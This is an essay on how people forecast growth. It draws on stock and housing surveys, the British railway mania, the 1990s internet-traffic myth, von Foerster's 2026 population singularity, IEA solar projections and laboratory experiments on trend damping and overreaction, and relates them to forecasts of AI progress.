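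Yet home buyers' forecasts for the next twelve months typically moved too little, most clearly in 2021. American house prices rose 20 percent in the year to that August, which Shiller and Thompson call the biggest one-year rise since 1946. Buyers raised their one-year forecasts, but these stayed far below the rate at which prices were rising, because buyers expected a slowdown that had not arrived by early 2022. Only 13 percent of the people contacted in 2021 replied, so the exact level of buyers' expectations is uncertain.

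Other answers hardly followed recent prices. In 2008, 90 percent of buyers in Alameda County, near San Francisco, said local prices were falling, but 80 percent agreed that it was a good time to buy because prices were likely to rise. In 2021, when nearly everyone there saw prices going up, 76 percent agreed. People who have just bought a house are probably more hopeful than their neighbours, but that doesn't explain why slightly fewer of them agreed in the boom than in the crash.

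Before the crisis of 2007–2009, home buyers were fairly realistic about the coming year but expected prices to rise too much over the next ten. Shiller and Thompson conclude that housing bubbles show up in these ten-year expectations. A wrong growth rate also causes a larger error over ten years than over one. If prices will grow by 5 percent a year, they will rise by 63 percent in a decade, while a buyer who expects 9 percent a year should forecast a rise of 137 percent. A buyer who neglects compounding and just adds 9 percent ten times will forecast 90 percent, which hides part of the excessive optimism.

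House buyers' one-year forecasts may have reacted too little to recent growth, and stock investors' too much, because growth in house prices is more likely to continue. A fast year for house prices is often followed by another, so buyers who give it little weight will guess too low. Stock returns carry over much less from one year to the next, so even a much weaker response to them can be too strong.

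### Fama's objection

If investors regularly push prices too high during a boom, returns after large price rises should be poor. The economist Eugene Fama says that returns aren't poor after such rises, and that nobody has found a systematic way to identify bubbles before they burst. Famous bubbles are a biased sample, because people remember the booms that collapsed and forget the rest.

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) looked for American industries between 1928 and 2012 whose stocks had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40 percent or more from some point in the next two years, which is the study's definition of a crash. The 19 that did not crash include health care, whose stocks doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65 percent a year for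 three years.

On average returns, Fama is mostly right. After a doubling, the industries matched the market over the next two years. But the risk of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up:

| Minimum rise over two years | US cases | US crashes | US further booms | Average US return relative to market, next two years | Crashes in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% | 36% |
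| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% | 67% |

For comparison, an American industry picked at a random date had a 14 percent chance of a crash in the following two years. For industries in other countries, the chance was 24 percent.

Average returns can be ordinary even when the risk of a crash is high, because some industries keep rising and those that crash often rise a good deal first. In the 21 American crashes, prices gained another 30 percent on average before they peaked. Computer hardware stocks qualified as a run-up in March 1999, doubled again within a year, and ended the second year 32 percent below their March 1999 level, so someone who had correctly called a bubble at the start would have seemed wrong for most of that time.

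The definitions make crashes look somewhat more common than booms. A crash requires a 40 percent fall from any point within the two years, while a boom requires a 40 percent gain over the whole two years, after subtracting the risk-free interest rate. Precious metals stocks, for example, count as a crash after 1979 even though they ended the two years 9 percent higher. The 40 cases are also not independent, because four are technology industries in the late 1990s and several others belong to the boom of the late 1920s.

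Still, results from other countries show the same pattern, and characteristics other than price also helped predict what followed a run-up. Run-ups were more likely to end badly if volatility had increased, if firms were issuing many new shares, if young companies had risen more than old ones, or if most of the rise had come late. At least five such characteristics still predicted returns after Greenwood and colleagues corrected for having tested many. Sales growth did not help distinguish the American run-ups that crashed from those that didn't.

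So Fama's objection refutes the claim that a big rise means a fall is coming. Investors may still project growth too far in the most extreme booms, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 15 American run-ups reached 150 percent, and their poor average return is not statistically distinguishable from the market's.

### What carries over to technology

A stock price already reflects people's forecasts. If everyone expects a company's profits to double, they bid up its shares now, and shareholders may get only an ordinary return later even if the profits do double. High returns therefore tend not to last. In the data that Barberis and colleagues set out to explain, returns carry over slightly at very short horizons and partly reverse over longer ones, so almost any extrapolation of past returns is too much.

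No comparable force limits the persistence of technological progress. An AI system's score on a test doesn't depend on whether forecasters predicted it. If 80 percent of the extra progress in an unusually fast year carried over into the next, an observer who responded as Gallup's investors did, with a $\lambda$ of about 0.09, would react far too little. Greenwood and Shleifer note that surveys can be useful predictors of employment growth and inflation, but that people forecast asset prices badly. Expectations about technology probably also rise after a period of fast progress, but showing that they rise too much would require first measuring how persistent the technology's growth is.

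The bubble mechanism applies even less to AI capabilities, because beliefs affect them only slowly. Optimism can attract money, chips and researchers that speed up progress, and disappointment can drive them away. Beliefs affect AI companies' share prices and investment in them much more directly, as they did in the railway and internet booms. Soaring valuations could therefore reflect investors' extrapolation rather than accelerating technology.

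Stock crash frequencies don't apply to AI progress either. When a forecast of a record score is too optimistic, progress is just slower than expected, which is easier to explain away than a collapse. A late burst in a stock's price is a warning sign, but there is no similar reason to expect AI capabilities to reverse after one.

Short memory is the investor habit most likely to carry over to forecasts of AI, because it concerns how people form beliefs rather than how markets work. Investors forecasting the market over a year and players ranking stocks for a week both gave information four periods old about a tenth of the influence of the latest, although a period was a quarter for the investors and a week for the players. The researchers chose those intervals, so the match may be a coincidence. But if people adjust their memory to the pace of the data, someone who follows every new AI model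 might base a forecast on a few months of releases. They would expect too much after a cluster of strong models and too little after a quiet spell, but could still be right on average, as Adam and colleagues found investors to be.

None of these surveys includes a question about whether growth itself is speeding up. An investor who expects last year's return to continue expects exponential growth, and most expected less than that. Even in January 2000, at the top of the internet boom, the Gallup answers correspond to an expected return of about 14 percent for the coming year. Investors' errors are therefore better evidence that people overestimate how long fast growth will last than that they expect it to accelerate.

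## Technology booms, hype and forecasts that ran too high or too low

The people who financed Britain's railways in the 1840s seem to have expected growth to speed up, an expectation of which there is little sign in the stock surveys. The network had grown tenfold between 1833 and 1843, from 208 to 2,044 miles, or about 26 percent a year. During the Railway Mania that followed, supporters talked of railways replacing most of the country's main roads within a few years, which would have meant another tenfold increase, to more than 20,000 miles, at almost 50 percent a year.

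In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) calculated how much revenue such a network would have needed. At the promised £20,000 a mile, 20,000 miles would cost £400 million. If running costs took a third of revenue, paying the 10 percent dividends shareholders hoped for would require revenue of 15 percent of capital, or £60 million a year. The lines that Parliament had approved by late 1846 would alone have needed about £30 million. Railway promoters employed "traffic takers" to estimate demand from the traffic on existing roads, and their forecasts add up to only £24 million.

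| Railway revenue around 1851 | Amount | Yearly growth from £6 million in 1845 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by investors' hopes | £30–60 million | 31–47% |
| Traffic takers' forecasts | £24 million | 26% |
| Odlyzko's check, using the traffic takers' older method | £9 million | 7% |
| Actual | £14.4 million | 16% |

Odlyzko's check uses a rule from the 1830s, when traffic takers assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the stagecoaches on its route. Their revenue forecasts were fairly accurate. Tax records showed roughly how much coach travel there was nationwide, so anyone could have doubled that figure and added something for freight. The result was so far below £24 million that rival lines must have been counting the same travellers. Odlyzko thinks this should have stopped investors. But the check was also wrong by more than a third, because it assumed that travel would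 jump once and then stay flat.

Experts had made a similar mistake just before the boom. Around 1841 the engineer James Walker advised students not to depend on Britain for work, since railways already joined the main towns, and in 1843 *The Economist* said that most of the great English lines were finished. The network reached almost 24,000 miles in about 1920, so the enthusiasts of 1845 were roughly right about its size but expected it about seventy years too early.

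Part of their confidence came from misreading the recent past. Nearly everyone believed that traffic on the first railways had exceeded all forecasts. Passenger numbers had, but people made shorter trips than expected, so revenue had not done nearly as well. On six prominent lines, 1843 revenue was 80 percent of the 1836 forecast, and construction had cost twice the estimate.

According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), the best-known index of railway shares fell by 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Most new lines earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year instead of the promised £2,000, and cost 50 to 100 percent more to build than promised. Charlotte Brontë's shares, issued at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20. Some economic historians deny that this was a bubble, arguing that dividends, growth and risk explain the share prices throughout. But even if investors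 behaved reasonably given what they knew, revenue fell far short of the forecasts.

### Internet traffic in the 1990s

Investors in telecommunications made a simpler mistake 150 years later when they relied on a growth rate that was already out of date. In April 1998 a US government paper reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The paper cited UUNET, one of the largest network operators. Odlyzko traced the claim in *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers.

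Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, collected what measurements there were for the main American networks:

| December | Terabytes per month | Yearly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | nearly 10-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 2-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2-fold |

Internet traffic doubled about every 112 days between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, so the claim that it doubled every 100 days was nearly right for those two years. Before and after them, traffic doubled about once a year. If it had kept doubling every 100 days after 1996, networks would have carried about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times the real figure.

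Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months through the late 1990s. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko takes the traffic of late 1994 and doubles it every three months for six years, which multiplies it by almost 17 million. Even with 500 million people online, each would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

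Extrapolation from recent data explains how this error began but not why it lasted so long. By 2000, anyone projecting the latest growth rate would have expected internet traffic to double in a year. Few people knew the latest rate, because most internet providers kept their statistics private. People also confused traffic with the capacity of the cables. In May 2000, UUNET's Mike O'Dell said the company's capacity was doubling every four months, but at the end of that year he said traffic was doubling only once a year. Railway investors had similarly confused passenger numbers with revenue.

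The belief in faster growth encouraged companies to lay far more cable than anyone needed. Powell (2002), then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told an investment conference that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and a reported $2 trillion in market value. The traffic myth doesn't explain all of these losses, since the industry also had accounting scandals and fierce competition. But it hurt even Global Crossing, an undersea cable company that didn't believe it and had planned for traffic to double every year. Competitors expecting much faster growth then laid cables too, and the glut helped to ruin the company.

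### A population singularity on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a forecast in *Science* that extended an acceleration explicitly. They supposed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate, so a larger population might become better at keeping its members alive. Its percentage growth rate would then rise with its size $N$:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=a_0N^{1+1/k}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N(t)=\frac{K}{(t_0-t)^k}.$$

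This is Ord's growth equation with an exponent of about 2. The curve is a hyperbola on which population becomes infinite at date $t_0$. Fitting it to 24 estimates of world population gave $K=1.79\times10^{11}$, $k=0.99$ and $t_0=2026.87$, or 13 November 2026. With $k$ so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before $t_0$.

The exact day, November 13, was a joke. The population mathematician Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the original paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

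The curve closely fit the population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, typically missing them by only about 7 percent. World population had grown at a rising rate, so no curve with a constant growth rate could have done as well. The forecast also seemed stable, since according to the paper, Napoleon could have used the same formula and the figures of his day to predict the date to within 30 years. However, a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a smooth record, so this fit was little evidence of how long the pattern would last.

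World population growth peaked at 2.28 percent in 1963, three years after publication, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population*. By 2020 it was below 1 percent (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*).

Yet the forecast seemed to be coming true for another thirty years. Umpleby's list of later papers includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. This was possible because the curve required growth of only about 1.6 percent in 1963, well below the actual rate. It required 2 percent by 1977 and 3 percent by 1994, while the actual rate kept falling. Total population therefore looked on track for decades after the acceleration had ended, although the percentage growth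 rate showed the change much earlier.

*End of the world in 2026?* dates the population's clear departure from the curve to around 2000. By the middle of 2025, the formula gave about 130 billion people, while the actual figure was 8.2 billion. On 13 November 2026, when the formula gave an infinite population, there were about 8.33 billion people, judging by StatisticsTimes' figures for July and its yearly increase.

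A growth curve fitted to data that include the years of slower growth can still have a singularity, a date at which it becomes infinite. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* used data up to 2023 and found a period of hyperbolic growth beginning around 1700. Extended forward, the curve for that period reaches its singularity in 2030.

Von Foerster's doomsday prediction is weak evidence of how people naturally forecast, because he didn't believe it. TIME reported this in 1960 in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, calls the paper tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster was arguing that societies would have to control their growth. The case is better evidence about feedback, because population growth stopped accelerating within five years despite a plausible mechanism and a close fit to nearly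 two thousand years of data.

### Forecasts that ran too low

The best-known underestimates are the solar power projections of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual installations. The agency's main scenario assumed that the amount of solar capacity installed each year would stay about the same, but it grew rapidly. Each new edition started from the higher figure and again projected nearly flat annual installations.

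The agency forecast a constant amount of new capacity each year, in effect repeating the most recent increase, so its projected total grew linearly. Its repeated upward revisions, like any linear forecaster's, mostly caught up with growth that had already happened.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) underestimates of solar growth became very large. In 2018, its main scenario had yearly additions of solar capacity falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). In 2025, the world was on course to add nearly 600 gigawatts (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025).

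Even the boldest scenarios in the IEA's outlooks since 1993 vastly underestimated solar power, according to a study reported in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). A scenario is not quite a forecast, since it shows what would follow from a given set of policies. The same study found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, according to a longer pv magazine account, so the agency was not simply pessimistic about growth. Total energy demand grows slowly, and a straight line approximates slow compounding well over a decade or two, but it was a terrible approximation for solar power.

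In its 2025 outlook, the IEA forecasts that solar additions will average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That is about the 2025 level. The IEA could be repeating its earlier mistake of forecasting nearly flat additions, but if solar power has reached the inflection point of its S-curve, such a forecast will be right this time.

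Forecasts that Moore's law would soon end underestimated progress for a different reason. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Growth did slow, and chips kept up roughly that pace for decades. Other engineers expected progress to stop when features shrank to about a micrometre, because they doubted that light could print anything finer. Manufacturers found ways to print features less than a tenth of that size. The engineers had identified a real obstacle to the methods they knew, but gave too little weight to the chance that someone would invent new ones. This mistake has little to do with misjudging compound growth.

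### Which cases people remember

These cases are a biased sample, like the famous bubbles that Fama distrusts, so counting them can't show which error is more common. Hoekstra's chart became famous because solar power exceeded the projections by so much, while the accurate forecasts of energy demand in the same reports got far less attention. The population forecast was memorable because it gave an exact date.

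*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a less famous British railway mania, in the 1830s, that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. Its success made sceptics less believable during the railway mania of the 1840s.

Many technologies have grown at moderate rates. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that the number of American phone calls rose by about 5.6 percent a year throughout the twentieth century. They also report that the number of modems in the United States grew by about 60 percent a year from 1965 to 1970, a rate that would have produced 200 billion by 2000. Forecasters around 1970 expected growth to slow to 25 to 30 percent a year, and it seems to have done so.

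A fair count would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. The consulting firm Gartner has published something like this every year since 1995, marking where it thinks various technologies are on its "hype cycle". The cycle is a curve of expectations that rises sharply after a breakthrough, peaks, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to a modest plateau as people learn what the technology is good for.

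Gartner's own records don't support its hype cycle well. If most technologies followed the cycle, forecasts would usually be too high at the peak and too low in the trough. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched the records for technologies that had passed through the cycle and found that the reports often didn't fit the model. Mullany (2016), in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, looked at more than 200 technologies from the yearly charts. Only a handful had moved through the whole cycle roughly as predicted, and more than 50 appeared in the charts for only a single year.

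The chart also can't represent a technology that never disappoints people, or one that disappoints them and never recovers, because Gartner puts every entry on the same curve. The curve tracks expectations, so a technology can improve steadily while its position rises and falls. AI's position at the peak or in the trough therefore doesn't help us judge whether its capabilities are speeding up.

### Overpaying for a technology that keeps growing

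Investors lost money in the railway and internet crashes, but both technologies kept growing. Railway revenue more than doubled between 1845 and 1851, even though the share index lost almost two-thirds of its value during those years. Internet traffic was still doubling every year when telecommunications shares collapsed in 2000.

Share prices already reflect expected growth, so even a fast-growing company can disappoint its shareholders. Suppose investors value a company on the assumption that its revenue will grow by 50 percent a year for five years, which would multiply it by 7.6. If revenue grows by 30 percent a year instead, which is still very fast, it multiplies by 3.7, and the company ends up with about half the revenue investors expected. They can also lose money when revenue grows as expected, if costs rise too much or competition pushes down prices.

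People debating whether AI is a bubble often blur this distinction. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. That month Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, compared the boom with the late 1990s. He thought a crash was possible but less likely to spread through the financial system, because technology companies were paying for much of the investment with their own cash instead of debt. He added that AI investment had risen by less than 0.4 percent of American GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2 percent during the internet boom.

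These warnings are about prices, profits and financial stability, so someone can accept all of them and still think that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, or faster. Better models alone don't show that the warnings are wrong, because AI companies have to earn enough from those models to justify what investors paid. A fall in AI share prices would be poor evidence that technical progress had slowed.

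A crash could still slow progress by reducing investment, but the effect might take years to appear. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new railway in 1846 and only 8 in 1850. Construction continued for years on lines already started, so the network was still growing quickly when investors had almost stopped proposing new ones.

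## The case that one habit produces both errors

People in laboratory experiments forecast too little growth for steep series, while railway promoters and many investors expected too much after a period of good results. One habit could produce both errors if people adjust the growth they see towards a rate they consider normal. They would then forecast too low when growth is fast and too high when it is slow.

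Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, looked for this pattern in three online experiments. The first produced 793 sets of forecasts, and the analysis kept 662 of them. Participants played the part of a company adviser. They saw a chart of 50 past sales figures and clicked on it to predict the next eight. The sales followed the curve

$$y = 50 + 300\left(\frac{x}{50}\right)^k,$$

where $x$ is the period and $y$ the height on the screen in pixels. Every curve reaches a height of 350 in period 50. It flattens if $k$ is below 1, is straight if $k=1$ and steepens if $k$ is above 1. Values of $k$ ranged from 0.2 to 2.25. Harvey and Reimers then added random noise, with a standard deviation of either 3 or 10 pixels.

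Participants forecast below the curves with $k$ of 1.5 or more, an error called trend damping. They forecast above the flattening curves, with $k$ of 0.2 and 0.4, which Harvey and Reimers named anti-damping. Both errors were larger for forecasts further into the future and when the data were noisier.

People would also produce these results if they simply expected the next step to be as large as the last, since their forecasts would then fall short of steepening curves and overshoot flattening ones. The second experiment is evidence against this explanation because all its series were straight lines, so anyone who expected equal steps would have been right every time. Harvey and Reimers paid 299 people in Britain to take part, with bonuses for accuracy. Half the design used a set of shallow lines and half used a set of steep ones, and two slopes appeared in both sets.

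| True slope (pixels per period) | Shallow set, low noise | Shallow set, high noise | Steep set, low noise | Steep set, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | – | – |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 | – | – |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | – | – |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | – | – | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | – | – | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | – | – | 5.42 | 4.89 |

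The average forecast was too steep for the shallowest lines and too shallow for the steepest. In the shallow set the errors nearly cancel, so averaging over slopes could hide them. That may be why Ciccione and colleagues found almost no bias when people extended straight lines.

### Why people don't simply adjust too little

The standard explanation of trend damping is that people start from the last value and adjust too little. If a line with a slope of 1.4 has reached 350, it will be at about 361 eight periods later, and someone who adjusts too little will forecast a value between 350 and 361. The participants' average slope of 1.77 leads to 364. Adjusting too little can't produce an overshoot, so it can't explain anti-damping. If the theory also allowed people to adjust too much, it would predict nothing until someone specified when each error occurs, as Harvey and Reimers point out.

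Another possibility is that participants drifted towards the average of the lines they had seen during the experiment. They clearly did this to some extent. When noise was low, they continued the line with a slope of 3.8 at a slope of 3.34 if the other lines were shallow, and 3.68 if the others were steep.

In the third experiment each person forecast only one series, so there was no set of lines to average. People still damped the straight line and the steepening curve, so the mix of series can't be the whole explanation of damping. The evidence for anti-damping was weaker, because it appeared for the flattening curve after Harvey and Reimers removed a quarter of the participants for outlying forecasts, but was not statistically significant with everyone included.

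Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the growth rates typical of their surroundings, where steep growth usually slows. The series people see in an experiment add to that experience, which would explain why the other lines mattered. Harvey and Reimers also cite a 1983 study in which Keren asked Canadians and Israelis to forecast exponentially rising food prices. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, were off by much less.

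Damping also appears to improve forecasts of real quantities. In tests on 1,001 real series, and later on 3,003, statistical methods that damped trends made better long-range forecasts than methods that continued them.

Some psychologists still defend a version of the anchoring explanation. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, showed 1,620 people a company's average salaries over about four years, either all at once or one month at a time. People who saw one month at a time gave more weight to the latest value and forecast more accurately. All the rising and falling trends were equally steep, so the experiment can't show whether people overshoot shallow ones. The results suggest that people who follow a technology release by release will damp its trend less than people who see the finished chart.

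### A weighted average

The simple formula for extrapolative expectations also describes this habit, if the rate a person considers typical takes the place of the long-run average:

$$\text{forecast growth} = w \times \text{observed growth} + (1-w)\times \text{typical growth},$$

where $w$ (the earlier $\lambda$), between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the data. Suppose $w=0.5$ and typical growth is 20 percent a year. Someone who observes growth of 100 percent will forecast 60 percent, and someone who observes 4 percent will forecast 12 percent. Over five years the first quantity grows 32-fold if its trend continues, but the forecast is only about 10-fold. The second grows by 22 percent, against a forecast of 76 percent.

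In the line experiment, fitting the formula to each column of the table gives rough estimates of the weight $w$ of 0.74 and 0.76 with low noise, and 0.60 and 0.42 with high noise. The fitted typical slope is 2.3 for the shallow set, close to the set's average of 2.2. For the steep set it is between 3.1 and 4.0, below the average of 4.6, as we would expect if people also brought expectations of shallower trends from outside the experiment. The slopes are measured in pixels, so these results support the form of the equation but don't show how much weight people give to a percentage growth rate.

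The formula can fit almost any forecasts if a researcher is free to choose the typical rate after seeing them. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that change what is typical, as Harvey and Reimers did with their two sets of lines, and check whether forecasts shift to match.

### When the axis reverses the error

Changing a chart's scale can also turn underestimation into overestimation, for a different reason. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed 95 students in Vilnius imaginary epidemic data for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. When the students estimated Czech cases for a day past the end of the chart, they guessed too low on the linear axis and too high on the logarithmic one.

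The high guesses probably came from misreading the logarithmic axis. One point on the chart lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which on a logarithmic axis is about 300. Only 42 percent of the students who saw that version chose 300, and many chose 500, as if the axis were linear. On the linear chart, 86 percent read the point correctly. Someone who extends the line correctly past the last data point but misreads the axis in the same way will still guess too high.

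The logarithmic axis did help people recognize the shape of growth. When asked whether Czech cases were more likely to follow the large Spanish outbreak or the small Finnish one, 96 percent of people answered correctly with the logarithmic chart and 60 percent with the linear one. So a person can understand from a chart that growth is exponential and still overestimate the level it will reach. Treating both axes as linear is enough to produce this reversal, without any belief about typical growth.

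### Reacting to a random series

Trend experiments show how people continue growth, but not how they respond when one new figure departs from it. Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, studied such responses with a series that has no trend:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Each value is a share $\rho$ of the previous one plus a random shock $\varepsilon$. The share $\rho$ is called the persistence, and the long-run average is zero. If $\rho=0.6$ and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 30. If $\rho=0$, the best forecast is zero whatever the latest value is.

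Participants saw 40 past values and then made forecasts for 40 rounds, learning the actual value after each. In the main experiment, each of 270 people recruited online saw a series with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Landier and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the forecasts, in which people gave about 75 percent weight to the correct forecast and 25 percent to their own earlier forecast for the same date, then added 46 percent of the latest surprise.

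Relying on earlier forecasts makes people react too little, while adding an extra share of the surprise makes them react too much. Suppose the latest value is 10 above the correct forecast and persistence is 0.6. The next forecast should rise by 6, but under the fitted rule a person raises it by $0.75\times6+0.46\times10$, or about 9. When persistence is zero, the forecast should not change, but the person still raises it by 4.6, so the excess is larger when persistence is low.

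The 40 rounds of feedback hardly helped, and the average participant scored 26 percent less than a simple statistical method would have. Expertise did not remove the error either. In a later experiment with 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science, the half who were told the form of the equation overreacted about as much as the rest.

In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) measured the same tendency by how strongly people's forecasts varied with the latest value, which gives the persistence their forecasts implied. Their main data come from the same February 2017 experiment, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

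| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Halfway between the true value and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The last column applies the weighted average to persistence instead of growth, with $w=0.5$ and a typical persistence of 1. The average fits surprisingly well. People seem to start by assuming that things will stay as they are, then move about halfway toward what the data show.

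Afrouzi and colleagues nevertheless reject misjudged persistence as the main explanation, because people also overreact when they forecast further ahead. If someone believes persistence is 0.7 when it is really 0.4, an unusual value should have almost no influence on their forecast for ten periods ahead, since $0.7^{10}$ is 0.03. In the experiments, its influence on such forecasts remained large.

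Their alternative is that people misjudge the long-run average, because the latest value comes to mind most easily and recalling older ones takes effort. In a simplified version, a person puts the average halfway between its true value, zero, and the latest value, $x$. With a persistence of 0.4, the forecast for the next period is $0.4x+0.6\times0.5x=0.7x$. A mistaken persistence of 0.7 would give the same forecast, so the two explanations can't be told apart one period ahead. But the forecast for ten periods ahead is still about $0.5x$, and only a misjudged average produces large errors that far into the future. This explanation would also fit the American home buyers whose ten-year forecasts were too high when their one-year forecasts were realistic.

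An earlier version of the paper, *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), also objected that a default level of persistence should make people underreact when persistence is above the default, but the data show no underreaction. This objection is weaker because, if the default is 1, none of the series in the experiment exceeds it. The near-perfect figure in the last row of the table also hides some overreaction. A series with a persistence of 1 wanders so far that forecasts will track its level closely even if people exaggerate each latest step, and the rule that Landier and colleagues fitted implies that they did.

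Professional forecasts show a similar pattern. In American economic forecasts and stock analysts' forecasts of company sales, Afrouzi and colleagues find more overreaction, or less underreaction, when the quantity being forecast is less persistent. The analysts underreacted for most companies. This fits the earlier findings that investors overreacted to returns that rarely last and house buyers underreacted to price growth that often continues.

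### Weak evidence and strong evidence

The same compression appears when people judge the strength of evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people that a computer had picked either a green or a purple deck with equal probability. The decks contained different shares of diamonds and spades. After seeing one card, participants stated how likely each deck was.

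If diamonds make up 52 percent of the green deck and 48 percent of the purple deck, drawing a diamond should raise the probability that the deck is green from 50 to 52 percent. If the shares are 90 and 10 percent, the probability should rise to 90 percent. Participants reacted too much to cards that justified a probability below about 60 percent and too little to those that justified 67 percent or more. The estimated switch from overreaction to underreaction was at 64 percent.

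Augenblick and colleagues define a signal's strength $S$ as the logarithm of the odds it justifies, starting from even odds. On average people treated it as

$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}.$$

By this formula, the card that justifies 52 percent moves people to about 53, and the card that justifies 90 percent moves them only to about 83. The first error is only about one percentage point, but it means people treat the card as about 1.6 times as strong as it is. With many such cards, a person's beliefs would swing much more than they should.

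On a logarithmic scale, the perceived strength is another weighted average, with 76 percent of the weight on the true strength and 24 percent on a typical strength, which equals the strength at the switching point. People who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning relied more on the typical strength, so they made larger errors in both directions. When participants saw several cards, they also gave too little weight to the number of cards.

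Augenblick and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds when real money is at stake, using prices in sports betting and stock options. Prices moved more than the information justified early on, when most news is only weakly related to the final outcome, and too little close to the end, when news becomes decisive. For options, the switch came about two weeks before expiry. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the cards, because prices combine many traders' beliefs with their attitudes to risk, but it covers more than 20,000 sporting events and millions of option prices.

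People show a related pattern when they judge whether a trend has changed. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports three experiments on how well people notice a switch in the process generating their data, such as a change in a market or a technology. Overreaction was most common when switches were rare and signals noisy, and underreaction when switches were frequent and signals precise. Massey and Wu attribute this to system neglect, meaning that people attend mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. A surprising figure is weaker evidence of a switch when the system rarely changes, but people don't discount it enough.

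*Demand Forecasting Behavior* found this with time series too. Forecasters overreacted to their latest errors when the environment was fairly stable and underreacted when it was unstable. The overreaction reduced their accuracy more than the underreaction did.

Economists have begun to combine such results into a single theory. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) propose a model in which people overreact more when signals are weaker and forecasts reach further ahead. The model covers these cases without a separate bias for each, but it is easier to build a model that fits known patterns than one that predicts new ones.

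### Whether noise makes people cautious

Noise seems to have opposite effects in these experiments. When Harvey and Reimers made their lines noisier, people relied less on the data and more on their idea of a typical slope. In the experiments on regime shifts, people tended to overreact when the data were noisy, meaning they relied on the data too much.

These results don't contradict each other, because a person can give noisy data less weight than clear data and still give it too much. Suppose the evidence deserves a weight of 0.6 when it is clear and 0.1 when it is noisy, and a person gives it 0.5 and 0.3. This person is more cautious with noisy evidence, but still overreacts to it strongly, while underreacting slightly to clear evidence. Harvey and Reimers measured whether forecasts moved away from the true trend, while the other experiments measured whether the reaction was larger than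 the evidence justified.

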